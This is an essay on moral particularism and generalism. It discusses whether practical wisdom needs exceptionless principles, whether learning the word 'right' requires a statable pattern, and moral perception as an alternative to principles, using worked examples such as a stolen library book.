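On Friday afternoon Ann finds her neighbour Ruth's name inside the book and learns that Tom stole it. If Ann is competent, she stops thinking that she should give it back to him. McKeever and Ridge ask how somebody could make such adjustments reliably in every new situation. According to Leibowitz, they answer that a practically wise judge knows in advance, and can put into words, every kind of consideration that could be a reason or defeat one. Otherwise, they think, her reliability would be a mystery. Schroeder reads them as arguing that she could not judge reliably unless there were a fairly small number of possible reasons and defeating conditions to check.

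If such lists exist, she no longer needs the hedges. Let P mean that an act would keep a promise, and let R mean that this is a reason to do it. Suppose that E₁ to Eₘ are all the enablers that promises require, and that D₁ to Dₙ are all the disablers. The default principle about promises then becomes an exceptionless one:

$$\forall x\,\big[(Px \wedge E_1x \wedge \dots \wedge E_mx \wedge \neg D_1x \wedge \dots \wedge \neg D_nx) \rightarrow Rx\big]$$

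This principle replaces the phrase "no other feature explains why not" with a finite list. The wise person will need a principle like this for each kind of reason, and principles about how the reasons combine.

Particularists such as Dancy hold that there is no limit to the number of properties that can sometimes matter morally. Margaret Little, another particularist, thinks that with a rich enough story even the change from Tuesday to Wednesday could make all the difference. McKeever and Ridge point out that generalists can agree with this in a sense. A utilitarian will say that the day of the week can affect an act's consequences, and a Kantian will say that it can be part of what somebody promised, but neither will count the day itself as a reason.

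They use the example of a promise to buy someone a plaid cap. They think it would be odd to say that the promise creates two reasons, one to keep the promise and another to buy a plaid cap. The second would add no weight to the first, and a reason with no weight is not a reason. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this argument hasty. The second reason might derive its weight from the first, so it would have weight that we must not count twice. People who are unaware of the deeper reason might even respond only to the derivative one. If so, nobody could list every reason that people respond to, although a list of the deeper reasons might still be finite.

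### The stolen book, step by step

Leibowitz calls the resulting picture of practical wisdom a mental checklist. If Ann is perfectly wise, she deals with the stolen book like this:

1. She goes through every kind of feature that can count for or against an act. Most are absent. She finds that she made a promise to Tom, that the book belongs to Ruth, and that Tom would enjoy finishing it.
2. She checks the enablers and disablers of each. Nobody forced her to promise, and Tom has not released her. But she promised without knowing that the book was stolen, and keeping her word would mean handing Ruth's property to a thief. So the promise does not count. Ruth's claim would not count if she had given the book away, but she hasn't.
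3. She adjusts the weights. Ruth needs the book for an exam on Monday, which makes her claim stronger. Tom could easily get another copy, which makes his enjoyment matter less.
4. She finds the exceptionless principle that covers reasons of these kinds with these weights, and deduces that she should give the book to Ruth.

If disablers can themselves be disabled, the second step requires further lists. For example, if Ruth heard about the theft and told Tom that he could lend the book to whomever he liked, the theft may no longer stop the promise from counting.

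The verdict seems right, but the second step raises a difficulty. One condition usually placed on promises is that they should not require anything impermissible. Ann can't check this without deciding whether it would be wrong to hand the book to Tom, which is close to what she wanted to find out. Leibowitz says that McKeever and Ridge want principles whose conditions are purely descriptive, so they would have to replace "impermissible" with a list of the non-moral features that make a promised act impermissible. That list would have to contain a large part of morality. A complete set of principles may still be possible, but nobody can finish the principle about promises until the principles for the rest of morality are nearly finished too.

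Suppose we change the case slightly, so that Tom's grandfather took the book from a monastery eighty years ago and the monastery has since closed. Most people would have to think about whether anyone still has a claim that should stop Ann from returning the book to Tom. While thinking, they might discover that it matters whether the monks have successors. On the checklist model, the wise person has no such discoveries to make about morality, because her list already contains everything that can weaken a claim to property. She only needs to look up the history.

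Leibowitz thinks the model looks implausible when applied outside morality. People often know that an act is dangerous, but they surely don't know in advance every feature that could make an act dangerous, or everything that could cancel or increase the danger. He also asks how the wise person knows when to consult her list. If she needs another checklist to recognise that a situation calls for moral assessment, she may need "checklists all the way down". If she can recognise it by skill, then her competence already depends partly on skill.

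McKeever and Ridge leave room for judgment. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they reject the idea that moral principles could be algorithms that anyone could apply mechanically to get the right answer. Ann may need judgment to tell whether Tom's hints put her under pressure to promise, but on their view she doesn't need it to work out that pressure matters.

### How far practical wisdom reaches

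On Dancy's own account, the wise person has a broad range of sensitivities and gets things right case by case, and "that is all there is to say on the matter." McKeever and Ridge think this leaves too much unexplained. They imagine a wise woman called Wanda who visits an entirely alien culture. Since she is practically wise, they say, she should be able to tell which acts and practices are right there, provided she has access to all the non-moral facts. Suppose the people there take one another's books without asking, and everyone understands this as an offer of friendship. Once Wanda learns this, she can see that nobody has a grievance over a missing book. The checklist explains how she can do this, since she arrived with all the moral knowledge she needed and had to learn only the facts.

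This argument works only if practical wisdom enables people to judge correctly in any completely new set of circumstances. Schroeder points out that particularists can believe in moral knowledge without believing that anyone has this ability. He finds the argument more persuasive where McKeever and Ridge appeal to people's engagement with fiction. Readers seem able to judge characters in invented worlds with strange customs. But most invented worlds still contain people who love, fear and betray one another, so they may not differ much from ours in morally relevant ways.

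Leibowitz makes a similar point with a woman called Wendy. At home, and in places fairly similar to home, Wendy's judgments are as reliable as Wanda's, and she can justify them equally well. But in radically alien environments she can form no moral judgments at all. Leibowitz thinks it far from obvious that Wendy isn't practically wise. If she is, a theory that explains her abilities is a theory of practical wisdom, even if it can't explain Wanda's.

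He compares Wendy's ability to the skill of an off-road motorcyclist. A good rider who has trained on some kinds of terrain will manage on slightly different terrain. She may struggle at first on completely unfamiliar terrain, but we would expect her to do better than unskilled riders and to learn faster. Moral skill might extend to new situations in the same way. If Wanda had enough time, information and practice in the alien culture, she might acquire the further skill she needs there.

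If Wanda has a complete checklist, unfamiliarity should not matter once she has the facts, though she may take longer to find them. If she has a skill instead, her judgment should get worse as situations become stranger, even when nobody hides facts from her, and it should recover with practice. The second pattern sounds more like the people most of us know. McKeever and Ridge could reply, correctly, that most of us are not fully wise, but then they can't use our experience of wise people as evidence that anyone is like Wanda.

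Leibowitz also asks what it means to have all the non-moral facts. If a supercomputer told Wanda the position and properties of every fundamental particle in the alien world, it would still seem absurd to expect her to work out from this what is right and wrong there. The example is a bit unfair to McKeever and Ridge, who presumably want Wanda to have facts about what people feel, expect and intend. But somebody has to decide which facts to collect and how to describe them. If Wanda finds it natural to describe the missing book as an offer of friendship, she has already made much of the moral judgment.

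Leibowitz raises a further objection, that the checklist makes moral knowledge all-or-nothing. Suppose that Ann, unlike Wanda, has never realised that threats can cancel a promise. She might pick the right principle in a case without threats, but she would have picked the same one if there had been threats, so it is doubtful that she knows the verdict. Anyone whose checklist has gaps would then have no moral knowledge except what others told them. On this view, it is hard to see how children could learn morality gradually.

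McKeever and Ridge have an answer because their argument has two stages. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, knowing that a particular act is wrong presupposes only default principles, and only practical wisdom requires the full set of exceptionless principles. Ann can therefore know that she should return an ordinary borrowed book even if her list has gaps. But this answer makes the second stage harder to defend. If ordinary people can have moral knowledge without the complete list, the wise may just do the same thing better. Leibowitz offers this as a rival hypothesis, and McKeever and Ridge need a reason to think that getting better eventually requires a different kind of knowledge.

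### Whether a judge must rule out every defeater

One possible reason is that a wise person has to be sure that nothing defeats her verdict. If the possible defeaters were endless, she could never finish checking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Thomas (2011) objects that this asks too much, because people can know something without being able to rule out every possible defeater. A 2015 chapter, *Should Generalism Be Our Regulative Ideal?*, also argues that McKeever and Ridge rely on assumptions that are too controversial, and that particularism gives a more defensible account of sound practical reasoning.

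Thomas's point is persuasive in Ann's case on Friday morning. She knew she had promised to return a book, and nothing suggested that Tom was a thief, so she didn't need to establish that he wasn't one. If the book really had been his, she would have known that she should take it back.

A generalist can still insist that Ann must be ready to respond to defeaters when they turn up. If she saw Ruth's name, heard the whole story from Tom, and still thought that she simply owed him the book, we would doubt her competence. But she can be ready to respond to a defeater without having it on a list beforehand, and she may never have thought about stolen books before she opened this one.

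Schroeder has a stronger argument that knowledge does not depend on short lists of reasons and defeaters. McKeever and Ridge accept that anything can be evidence for anything, and that just about anything can defeat a piece of evidence. Ruth's name inside the cover is evidence that the book belongs to her. A second-hand shop's price underneath would make it much weaker evidence, and it would be stronger again if Ruth had told Ann that she never sells books. Nobody could write down everything that might bear on the question, yet people know whose book it is. If knowledge in general doesn't require a manageable list of reasons and defeaters, the mere fact that people have moral knowledge can't show that moral reasons come in such a list.

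McKeever and Ridge reply that moral reasons and reasons for belief have very different structures, which may be true. A generalist might add that people who misread evidence often find out they were wrong, as when Ruth comes round to ask for her book, while it is less clear how people who misjudge moral reasons would find out. But this extra premise about morality needs its own defence. Even with her checklist, Wanda still needs open-ended judgment. Before she can use the entry about stolen property, she has to work out from the evidence whether anyone stole anything.

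Väyrynen raises a more basic doubt about the argument. Even if people could have moral knowledge only when the relevant factors are few enough to check, it is not obvious why this should limit how complicated morality is. Perhaps morality is more complicated than anyone could master, and people have moral knowledge only where it is simple. The possibility of Wanda would rule this out, but Schroeder and Leibowitz dispute that possibility.

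### Hedged principles that explain their exceptions

Väyrynen is a generalist, but he doesn't think principles need a complete list of exceptions. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, he starts from the thought that if a feature is a reason, we can ask why it is one. He calls the answer the feature's "normative basis". An exception is permissible when this basis is missing.

He illustrates this with two toy theories about lying. On the first, the fact that something is a lie counts against it when, and because, lying helps to undermine useful practices such as trusting what people say. On the second, it counts against it when, and because, the listener is owed the truth. Neither theory mentions board games, but both can be applied to Diplomacy, a game that is no fun unless the players lie constantly. The first implies that there is no reason not to lie during the game if lying there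 does not damage trust outside it. The second may give the same result, because the players agreed to a game they knew involved lying. Neither theory mentions death squads either, but the second can explain why there is no reason to tell the truth to a government death squad that is looking for your daughter, since its agents have no right to know where she is.

Someone who understands why lying is wrong can therefore recognise exceptions she has never come across. Ann might do the same with promises. Suppose a promise matters because the other person is entitled to rely on it. Tom isn't entitled to rely on getting Ruth's book back, so the promise gives Ann no reason to return it to him. She can see this without a list of exceptions that mentions stolen books, and she can start thinking about the monastery by asking what Tom is entitled to.

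This is the most serious challenge to the second stage, because it explains how people can deal with new situations while still allowing for principles. But it may be closer to exceptionless principles than it appears. If lying counts against an act whenever the listener is owed the truth, then "there is always a reason not to lie to someone who is owed the truth" seems to have no exceptions. Väyrynen says that a hedged principle can hold without exception within a restricted range of cases. He just doesn't require the exceptions to be listed one by one. The drawback is that the principle now contains a phrase like "owed the truth", and Wanda will need judgment to decide who is owed the truth in an alien culture. The two toy theories also imply different verdicts in some cases, so she will sometimes go wrong if she has the wrong explanation of why lying matters.

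### Grasping a principle without deducing from it

Generalists also need not claim that Wanda works down a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on their behalf that the argument concerns a highly idealised person and asks what best explains her reliability. On this reply, she must grasp the principles at least implicitly but, as with the rules of logic, need not use them as premises. This fits a point near the end of McKeever and Ridge's book. Leibowitz reports that they think their view is compatible with psychological theories on which people classify a new thing by comparing it with a typical example or with remembered examples, neither of which resembles working down a list.

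Leibowitz calls this reading "rational reconstruction" and finds it unsatisfactory. An explanation has to be true, he says, so if Wanda does not go through the checklist, the checklist can't explain how she knows. He also doubts that she uses something like it unconsciously, because McKeever and Ridge said that she can articulate all the potential reasons and defeaters, and because it would be remarkable if philosophers could discover an unconscious mechanism just by reflecting on the possibility of wisdom. He thinks a looser model, somewhere between a checklist and a skill, would be more plausible. But it would also, in his view, allow explanations without exceptionless principles, and so would not threaten particularism.

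His reply works well against the idea that Wanda reaches her verdicts by using a checklist, but less well against the claim that her verdicts must fit a set of principles, however she reaches them. We can partly explain why a pocket calculator is reliable by pointing out that its answers conform to the rules of addition, even if we know nothing about its circuits.

We already know the calculator's rules, though, whereas the argument was supposed to show that there are rules behind Wanda's verdicts. She has a finite brain, so something finite in her produces those verdicts. But a complete wiring diagram of her brain would not be a moral principle, since it would not explain why any act is right, and nobody could learn morality from it. To get from a finite brain to a manageable set of principles, McKeever and Ridge must also claim that a finite mind can be reliable in so many situations only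 by tracking a small number of features that explain the verdicts. Schroeder's point about evidence is a reason to doubt that claim.

McKeever and Ridge have a stronger objection to Dancy. He wrote that a virtuous person brings nothing to a new situation except "a contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". That hardly explains why she does better than anyone else. Leibowitz admits that the skill account is thin, but he adds that McKeever and Ridge needed to show that particularists cannot explain wisdom, and a thin account may still be correct.

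McKeever and Ridge want people to revise their principles when new considerations come up, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what guides the revision. If it is an ability without content, McKeever and Ridge have accepted what they criticise in Dancy. If it is higher-level principles, it is tempting to think of those as an algorithm, which they also reject. Leibowitz notices a related problem. If people deduce their verdicts from principles, it is difficult to see how a verdict could ever show that a principle needs correcting.

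So particularists must still explain what a competent person has learned from old cases that helps her with new ones, but the argument does not show that she has learned a complete set of exceptionless principles. McKeever and Ridge themselves describe a corporate whistleblower who acts on nothing more complicated than "Deceiving people for profit is wrong". They admit that people regularly follow "shockingly crude rules" that could never serve as standards, but they think following such rules can still be reliably connected with acting rightly.

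## Whether learning the word "right" requires a pattern that can be stated

Even someone who judges by skill once had to learn the word "right", and nobody learns it by hearing about every right act. A child hears adults say that it was right to share the cake and to own up about the window, and wrong to take her brother's bicycle. After a limited number of examples she starts applying the words to acts that nobody has discussed with her, and most of the time other people agree with her. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that particularists cannot explain this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

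1. People learn "right" from finitely many examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new acts.
3. They could not do this unless right acts had something in common that they had latched on to.
4. People judge an act by what it is like in non-moral respects, so what right acts have in common must be something that non-moral terms can describe, even if the description is very complicated.
5. So right acts, described non-morally, form a pattern that somebody could in principle state.

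They support the fourth step with an example. We hear that somebody broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide that she was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we go back to our first verdict. Each time, new non-moral information changes our minds.

The argument targets shapelessness, the claim that the acts a moral word applies to have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains why particularists might seem committed to this claim. If all right acts shared some non-moral feature, such as maximising happiness, a principle could link that feature to rightness.

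Jackson, Pettit and Smith also offered particularists a way out, though they expected particularists to dislike it. Particularists could say that right acts have only their rightness in common, and that rightness is a property of its own kind, as Moore thought goodness was. Lawton (2015), in *Rational Argument in Moral Philosophy*, reports Dancy's reply that describing a position is not objecting to it. But Dancy thought it would be strange if telling right from wrong depended on accepting Moore's metaphysics, so he looked for an account of learning that does not require it.

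### What a learner can infer from a few cases

Suppose that only twelve yes-or-no features ever matter morally. Four of them are reasons for or against an act, and each reason has two disablers.

| Reason | Weight | Disablers |
|---|---|---|
| The act keeps a promise | +2 | Somebody forced the promise; the other person has cancelled it |
| The act relieves pain | +3 | The sufferer has refused help; somebody else is already helping |
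| The act takes someone's property | −2 | The owner has agreed; the owner has thrown the thing away |
| The act deceives someone | −2 | Everyone is playing a game of bluff; the listener is planning a murder |

Let rᵢ be 1 if a reason is present and 0 if it is absent, and treat its two disablers, dᵢ₁ and dᵢ₂, in the same way. With wᵢ for the weight, the score of an act is

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,r_i\,(1-d_{i1})(1-d_{i2})$$

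and the act is right if S is at least zero. For example, a man takes his neighbour's ladder without asking, to reach a child who is lying on a roof with a broken arm. The score is 3 − 2 = 1, so he acts rightly. If a fire crew is already lifting the child down, his help no longer counts, the score is −2, and he should leave the ladder alone.

Twelve yes-or-no features make 2¹², or 4,096, possible cases. A learner who doesn't know how the features combine to determine the verdict needs to be told the verdict for each case separately. Even after 4,095 verdicts, she can't work out the last, because either verdict would be consistent with everything she has heard.

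A learner who expects reasons and disablers has a much easier task. She has to find the weight of each of the four reasons and which reason each of the eight disablers disables, which makes twelve settings. The 4,096 cases then fall into sixteen kinds, according to which of the four reasons are in force.

She may also have to discover which features are the reasons. If each weight can be any whole number from −3 to 3 except zero, there are about 1.6 billion possible patterns. If each yes-or-no answer ruled out half of the remaining patterns, 31 answers would be enough to pick out one. Real verdicts would not divide the patterns so evenly, so she would need more than 31, but far fewer than 4,096.

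More complicated reasons make the difference larger. *Moral Reasons* (Dabbagh, 2006) describes a classification by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that includes "reversers". Suppose Roger has promised to lend Julia £5,000. If Julia later tells him not to pay, this cancels his reason to pay and also gives him a reason not to. Adding one reverser for each of the four reasons raises the number of cases from 4,096 to 65,536, but raises the number of settings only from twelve to sixteen.

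Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that if people can judge new cases reliably after a limited number of examples, their verdicts must be compressible, meaning that something much shorter than a full list of verdicts can generate them. Nobody could learn verdicts that varied from case to case without any order. But particularists don't have to deny that the verdicts have some order, because, as Tsu points out, right acts may lack a common feature and still be orderly to some degree.

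The example does not show that the learner has the twelve settings in her head. She might remember sixty judged cases and treat each new act like the one it most resembles. She could then do quite well on new cases without believing anything general about promises, and she would have no principle to state if asked.

The example also simplifies her task by giving her the list of features. Outside it, she would have to notice for herself that the fire crew matters and the colour of the ladder doesn't. It is also unclear whether all the listed features are non-moral. To know whether somebody "forced" a promise, or who "owns" a ladder, she may already need some sense of what people are entitled to demand of one another.

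Dancy doubts that there has to be a useful description of the kind the table gives. A complete description of a wrong act is too detailed to fit a second one, and the features that make one act wrong may not count against another. According to Lawton, Dancy allows that a description of intermediate length might still guarantee the verdict, as "takes property without the owner's agreement, and so on" does in the table. Dancy thinks finding one would be a matter of luck and that we don't need one to explain learning. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think we do, so the disagreement depends largely on whether learning can be explained another way.

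### Family resemblance and prototypes

Wittgenstein thought that people learn some words without finding anything common to all the things those words name. Tennis, chess and patience are all games, but he could find no feature that all games share. One game may resemble a second in one way, and the second may resemble a third in another, like members of a family. If "right" works like "game", right acts need not share a non-moral feature.

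Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that such things still have a disjunctive feature in common. If games one and two share feature F₁, games two and three share F₂, and games three and four share F₃, then all four have the feature of being F₁ or F₂ or F₃. Tsu distinguishes this from the trivial feature of being game one or game two or game three or game four, since any four things would share a feature of that kind. F₁, F₂ and F₃ might help someone recognise a fifth game, which the trivial feature could not do.

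Family resemblance can be orderly. Suppose that something is a game if it has at least three of these five features: it has rules, it has a winner, it takes skill, people do it for fun, and nothing serious depends on it. Sixteen of the 32 possible combinations are then games. No feature belongs to all sixteen, yet the rule can be stated in one sentence. So the lack of a shared feature does not show that a concept is shapeless.

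That rule for games is invented and probably wrong. According to Tsu, the philosopher Jay Garfield objects that a pattern has to be short and clear for people to learn it, because human minds are limited. But hardly anyone has produced a convincing formula even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that our ability to go on to new cases reveals a pattern whether or not we can put it into words. That seems reasonable, since English speakers say "big red balloon" and not "red big balloon", though few could tell you why. Tsu replies that we still need an account of how people learn a pattern too complicated for them to express. Until we have one, the pattern is only the best explanation so far, and a better one could replace it.

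In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argues that people can acquire moral concepts from instances without finding the kind of similarity that only a generalist can accept. According to Lawton, Dancy relies partly on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. This suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like and compare other animals with them, instead of checking for something that every bird has. Similarly, a child might start from typical wrongs, such as kicking a dog for fun, and judge other acts by how similar they are to these.

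Dancy describes a prototype as a real, concrete instance. Lawton objects that this confuses a prototype with a model example. A person's prototype of a bird may combine the typical features of many birds without matching any actual bird.

The more serious difficulty is that closeness to a prototype is itself a pattern. To judge whether an act is close enough to kicking a dog to be wrong, we have to say which features count, how much each counts, and how close is close enough. Anyone who could write this down would have a finite rule for applying "wrong", much like the rule about three features out of five, so appealing to prototypes doesn't help defend shapelessness.

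They may still rescue particularism. The recipe would describe how the child sorts acts, but it would not explain why any of them is wrong. Its resemblance to kicking a dog is not what makes lying to a friend wrong. A moral principle has to help explain why acts are right or wrong, and a measure of similarity does not do that. The child would therefore have learned a pattern, but she might not have learned a moral principle.

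Prototypes are probably not all the child needs, though. Cutting open a patient in surgery looks a lot like a stabbing. Lawton reports Väyrynen's suggestion that principles help people correct prototypes by discounting misleading similarities, giving some features more weight, and adding features that the prototype lacks. *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts* also interprets existing psychological studies as showing that people sometimes classify acts using background theories about them, rather than relying only on prototypes. A child who knows what surgery is for can use that knowledge to tell it from a stabbing.

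Tsu mentions another rival, the philosopher John Horty's account of default reasoning. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that Tweety flies, and you withdraw the conclusion when you hear that Tweety is a penguin. For Horty, being competent with "bird" means knowing such defaults and knowing when they fail. Tsu objects that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot accommodate this, since not all birds fly. But their argument is about the ability to tell whether something is a bird, which is different from the ability to infer that it flies. Particularists would also have trouble relying on defaults, because "birds fly unless something prevents it" looks very much like a hedged principle.

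Dancy also appealed to neural networks, which can learn to sort cases without stored rules. Critics reply that a network could not reach stable answers if there were no pattern to find.

### Going on in the same way

McDowell attacks the third step of the argument, the claim that latching on to a pattern explains how people go on to new cases. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and eventually writes 996, 998, 1000. We expect 1002 next, but suppose he writes 1004 and then 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before.

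Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits the instruction "add 2". It also fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", and endlessly many other rules. The teacher can give him a second rule for applying the first, but he may take that in an unexpected way too. McDowell concludes that we are confident in 1002 because we expect the pupil to find the same things natural as we do, and that we cannot explain this confidence by imagining a formula in his mind that determines every later step. Tsu quotes a passage that McDowell takes from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who holds that our agreement about words depends on shared "routes of interest and feeling", including a shared sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and what counts as forgiveness.

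Tsu adds an example about filial piety, the respect that children owe their parents. An elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his very old parents. People who grew up in Chinese society may see this as an act of filial piety. On Tsu's view, an outsider could notice everything that several such dances have in common and still lack the concept, with no idea why anyone calls the dances pious or what else might be called pious.

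This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a pattern explains learning by itself. The learner with twelve features has the same difficulty as the teacher. Her first few verdicts fit the pattern in the table, but they also fit a vast number of tables with no order. She can learn only if she shares her teachers' tendency to treat certain cases as alike and others as different.

But McDowell's example cannot show that there is no pattern in right acts, because it is about adding 2, a pattern that is easy to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if such arguments establish particularism, they establish it wherever people use concepts. Morality would then be no less principled than arithmetic, which most generalists would accept.

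Dabbagh even uses Wittgenstein against particularism, arguing that people must conform to general patterns in how a moral word is used if they are to use it correctly and consistently. These patterns emerge as people use the word, rather than being fixed in advance. A particularist could probably accept such patterns, as long as nobody claims that they could be written out beforehand and used to decide the next case.

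### Weak and strong shapelessness

McDowell suggests that however many right acts we list in non-moral terms, there may be no non-moral way to group just those acts together. We may have to understand the word "right" to see why they belong together. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* points out that this claim can mean two things.

Weak shapelessness is the claim that no non-moral grouping is part of what "right" means, so somebody can fully understand the word without knowing any non-moral description that fits all right acts. Strong shapelessness is a claim about the acts themselves, that no independently intelligible non-moral similarity unites all and only the right acts, real and possible, and that we would not find one even with the best moral theory.

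Weak shapelessness is plausible, since utilitarians and Kantians both understand "right" but disagree about which acts are right. But it does not refute the conclusion of the pattern argument. Suppose that the right acts are exactly those that maximise happiness, and that this is a discovery about right acts and not part of the meaning of the word. Then weak shapelessness is true, but there is still a pattern that anyone can state. To deny that such a pattern exists, particularists need strong shapelessness.

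Väyrynen finds no direct argument for strong shapelessness in the literature. McDowell only tried to remove a prejudice against it by showing that supervenience does not rule it out. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, morality and other evaluative matters may be shapeless. He replies that they may equally well not be shapeless.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that strong shapelessness conflicts with the truism that words apply to things because of what the things are like. If right acts had nothing in common at the non-moral level, people would be consistently applying one word to a collection with no pattern. Tsu replies with the example of "jade". The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition and may also differ in colour, yet people apply it to both and to nothing else.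 Every piece of jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu considers this disjunctive feature trivial, as he does the feature of being either a killing or a theft.

This seems too quick. A disjunction is useless when every new case requires adding another item, but "jadeite or nephrite" is short and complete, and a mineralogist can use it to classify a stone that nobody has seen before. Similarly, if the wrong acts were exactly the killings and the thefts, that would be an important discovery, and generalists would welcome it.

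Words for states of mind are a better example for the particularist. Väyrynen notes that, for all we know, no physical similarity unites all pains or all beliefs. Different kinds of brains might support the same belief. Yet children learn the word "belief" and then apply it to strangers without knowing anything about brains. If strong shapelessness is true of beliefs, learning a word does not require a pattern at the lower, physical level, even though beliefs depend on physical facts. Learners can respond to what people say and do. Likewise, children might learn "wrong" by responding to cruelty and unfairness, even if no non-moral description captures all cruel and unfair acts.

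The child must respond to something when she notices cruelty, such as a scream or a smirk, as a defender of the pattern argument will point out. The same is true when she notices what someone believes. But she relies on different physical signs on different occasions, so her responding to them doesn't show that they form a pattern in physical terms. Väyrynen concludes that if words of many kinds are shapeless in this way, shapelessness reveals nothing special about morality, and we should not expect it to support particularism.

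Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to how people argue. Opponents of contraception who call it unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles, and such challenges make sense only if non-moral similarities matter. Tsu replies that this argument depends on how we measure similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are alike by some measures and very different by others, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not say which they mean.

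They allow that a more limited position, which they call restricted particularism, escapes their argument from supervenience, but they think it conflicts with this feature of moral debate. Lopez de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, disagrees. He accepts that people who argue about moral questions commit themselves to the relevance of non-moral similarities, but he explains this commitment by what they presuppose in the conversation. He connects this explanation with theories such as David Lewis's, on which values depend on how people would respond to things in suitable conditions. People who debate contraception may take for granted that they would respond alike to like cases. This would explain why the question about spectacles needs an answer, without requiring a non-moral formula that fits every wrong act.

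### Whether having the concept already involves principles

Some generalists argue that a person cannot have the concept of wrongness without some grasp of a moral principle. If so, every competent judge has at least one principle, however she learned the word "wrong."

The boldest way to argue that moral competence requires moral principles is to define "right". If "right" meant "maximises happiness", for example, anyone who understood the word would be committed to utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no such definition has come close to general agreement, and that nobody attracted to particularism would accept one.

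A more cautious version uses concepts such as justice and kindness, which both describe an act and seem to evaluate it. Perhaps nobody fully understands "just" without seeing that the justice of an act is a reason to do it. Dancy denies even this for most such concepts. In his entry on particularism for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that its being considerate is no reason to do it. Someone who agrees with him does not seem confused about the word "considerate".

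Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau offer examples that are harder for a particularist to deny. They argue that some substantive moral claims, which they call moral fixed points, are conceptual truths. One is that slaughtering people for recreation is wrong, at least to some degree. If someone sincerely rejected this, we might well wonder whether she meant what we mean by "wrong".

If Christopher Peacocke is right about concepts, people can grasp such a truth without being able to state it. Newton and Leibniz used the idea of a limit successfully long before anybody could define it properly. Peacocke explains this by saying that they had an "implicit conception" of a limit, which guided their use of the idea. A child who has never heard of moral philosophy may have a similar conception of wrongness. She would then know a principle tacitly, although it takes further argument to show that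 somebody has such knowledge and does not merely behave as if she did.

Mackie, who thought that nothing is morally wrong, is an obvious problem for this approach. One could reply that he had the concept and made a mistake about what follows from it. But if a person can have the concept and reject the principle, it is harder to use her mastery of the concept as evidence that she grasps the principle.

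A weaker claim would avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts one from T. M. Scanlon, who held that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon did not offer this as an account of what "wrong" means, but if it were one, anyone who called an act wrong would be committed to there being some principle against it, even if she did not know the principle and could not discover it. This would be enough for generalism about moral truth, but it would not explain how she judged the act correctly, because a principle she could never discover cannot have guided her.

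Moral fixed points, such as that it is wrong to slaughter people for fun, could guide a child only in easy cases. She would still have to judge whether a man may take his neighbour's ladder, and whether he may still take it once a fire crew has arrived.

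## Moral perception and trained sensitivity as an alternative to principles

Particularists think that upbringing and practice can teach a child to judge cases like the ladder without giving her principles. Some compare what she acquires to perception, because she comes to see what a situation calls for. Others compare it to a skill, such as riding a bicycle or speaking a language. Many particularists use both comparisons, but they suggest different accounts of what she learns and how she discovers her mistakes.

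### Seeing what a situation calls for

McDowell mentions someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. Suppose Clare is about to leave for the party when her friend Sam comes round to return an umbrella. He says he is fine, but he doesn't go. Clare notices that he is in trouble and would like to talk, so she stays. She could have dwelt on other facts, such as that she had been looking forward to the party all week. In McDowell's terms, Sam's trouble is the salient fact for her, the one she sees as the reason to act. McDowell doesn't think a ranking of concerns, with friends above parties, could have picked out this fact for her, because no ranking made in advance would be right for every predicament.

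Clare may have learned to notice such things through the kind of teaching McDowell describes. Adults tell or show a pupil what to do in a few cases and talk a little about why. They never state a principle that would settle all later cases, yet the pupil goes on to judge new cases for herself. McDowell prefers to say that the teaching has enriched her sense of which situations are alike. He argues that supposing she extracted a formula from the examples makes her progress no easier to understand, since she would have had to guess a formula that none of her teachers could state. His account may be true, but it doesn't explain much either, and he calls it a remarkable fact that people can learn in this way.

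McDowell also argues that nobody can train one virtue at a time. Suppose Clare has promised her spare room to a stranger, and Sam will be upset if he can't have it. Someone who responded only to other people's feelings would give Sam the room. To be kind without being unfair, Clare has to notice the stranger's claim and see that it matters more here. He concludes that the virtues are all aspects of a single complex sensitivity.

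His view of what this sensitivity detects is quite demanding. Once a virtuous Clare sees Sam's trouble clearly, it silences the attractions of the party. Here and now they give her no reason to leave, so she has nothing to weigh against his trouble. If she has to struggle against the wish to go, she shows only self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue. The view is plausible for the party but less so for the woman who broke a promise so that she could help at a road accident. She saw clearly what to do, but her promise still counted for something, since she owed her friend an apology.

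McDowell, following Aristotle, thinks a desire can cloud someone's view of a situation. If Clare badly wanted to go to the party, for example, she might take Sam at his word. McDowell also warns that selfish fantasy distorts people's vision so much that nobody should be confident of having got things right. Other people can help her see what matters. Her brother might say "Don't you see?" and point out that it hasn't rained for a week, so the umbrella was hardly urgent. Or he might say something general about what friends are for. McDowell counts such remarks as real arguments, even though they don't compel her to agree as a proof would.

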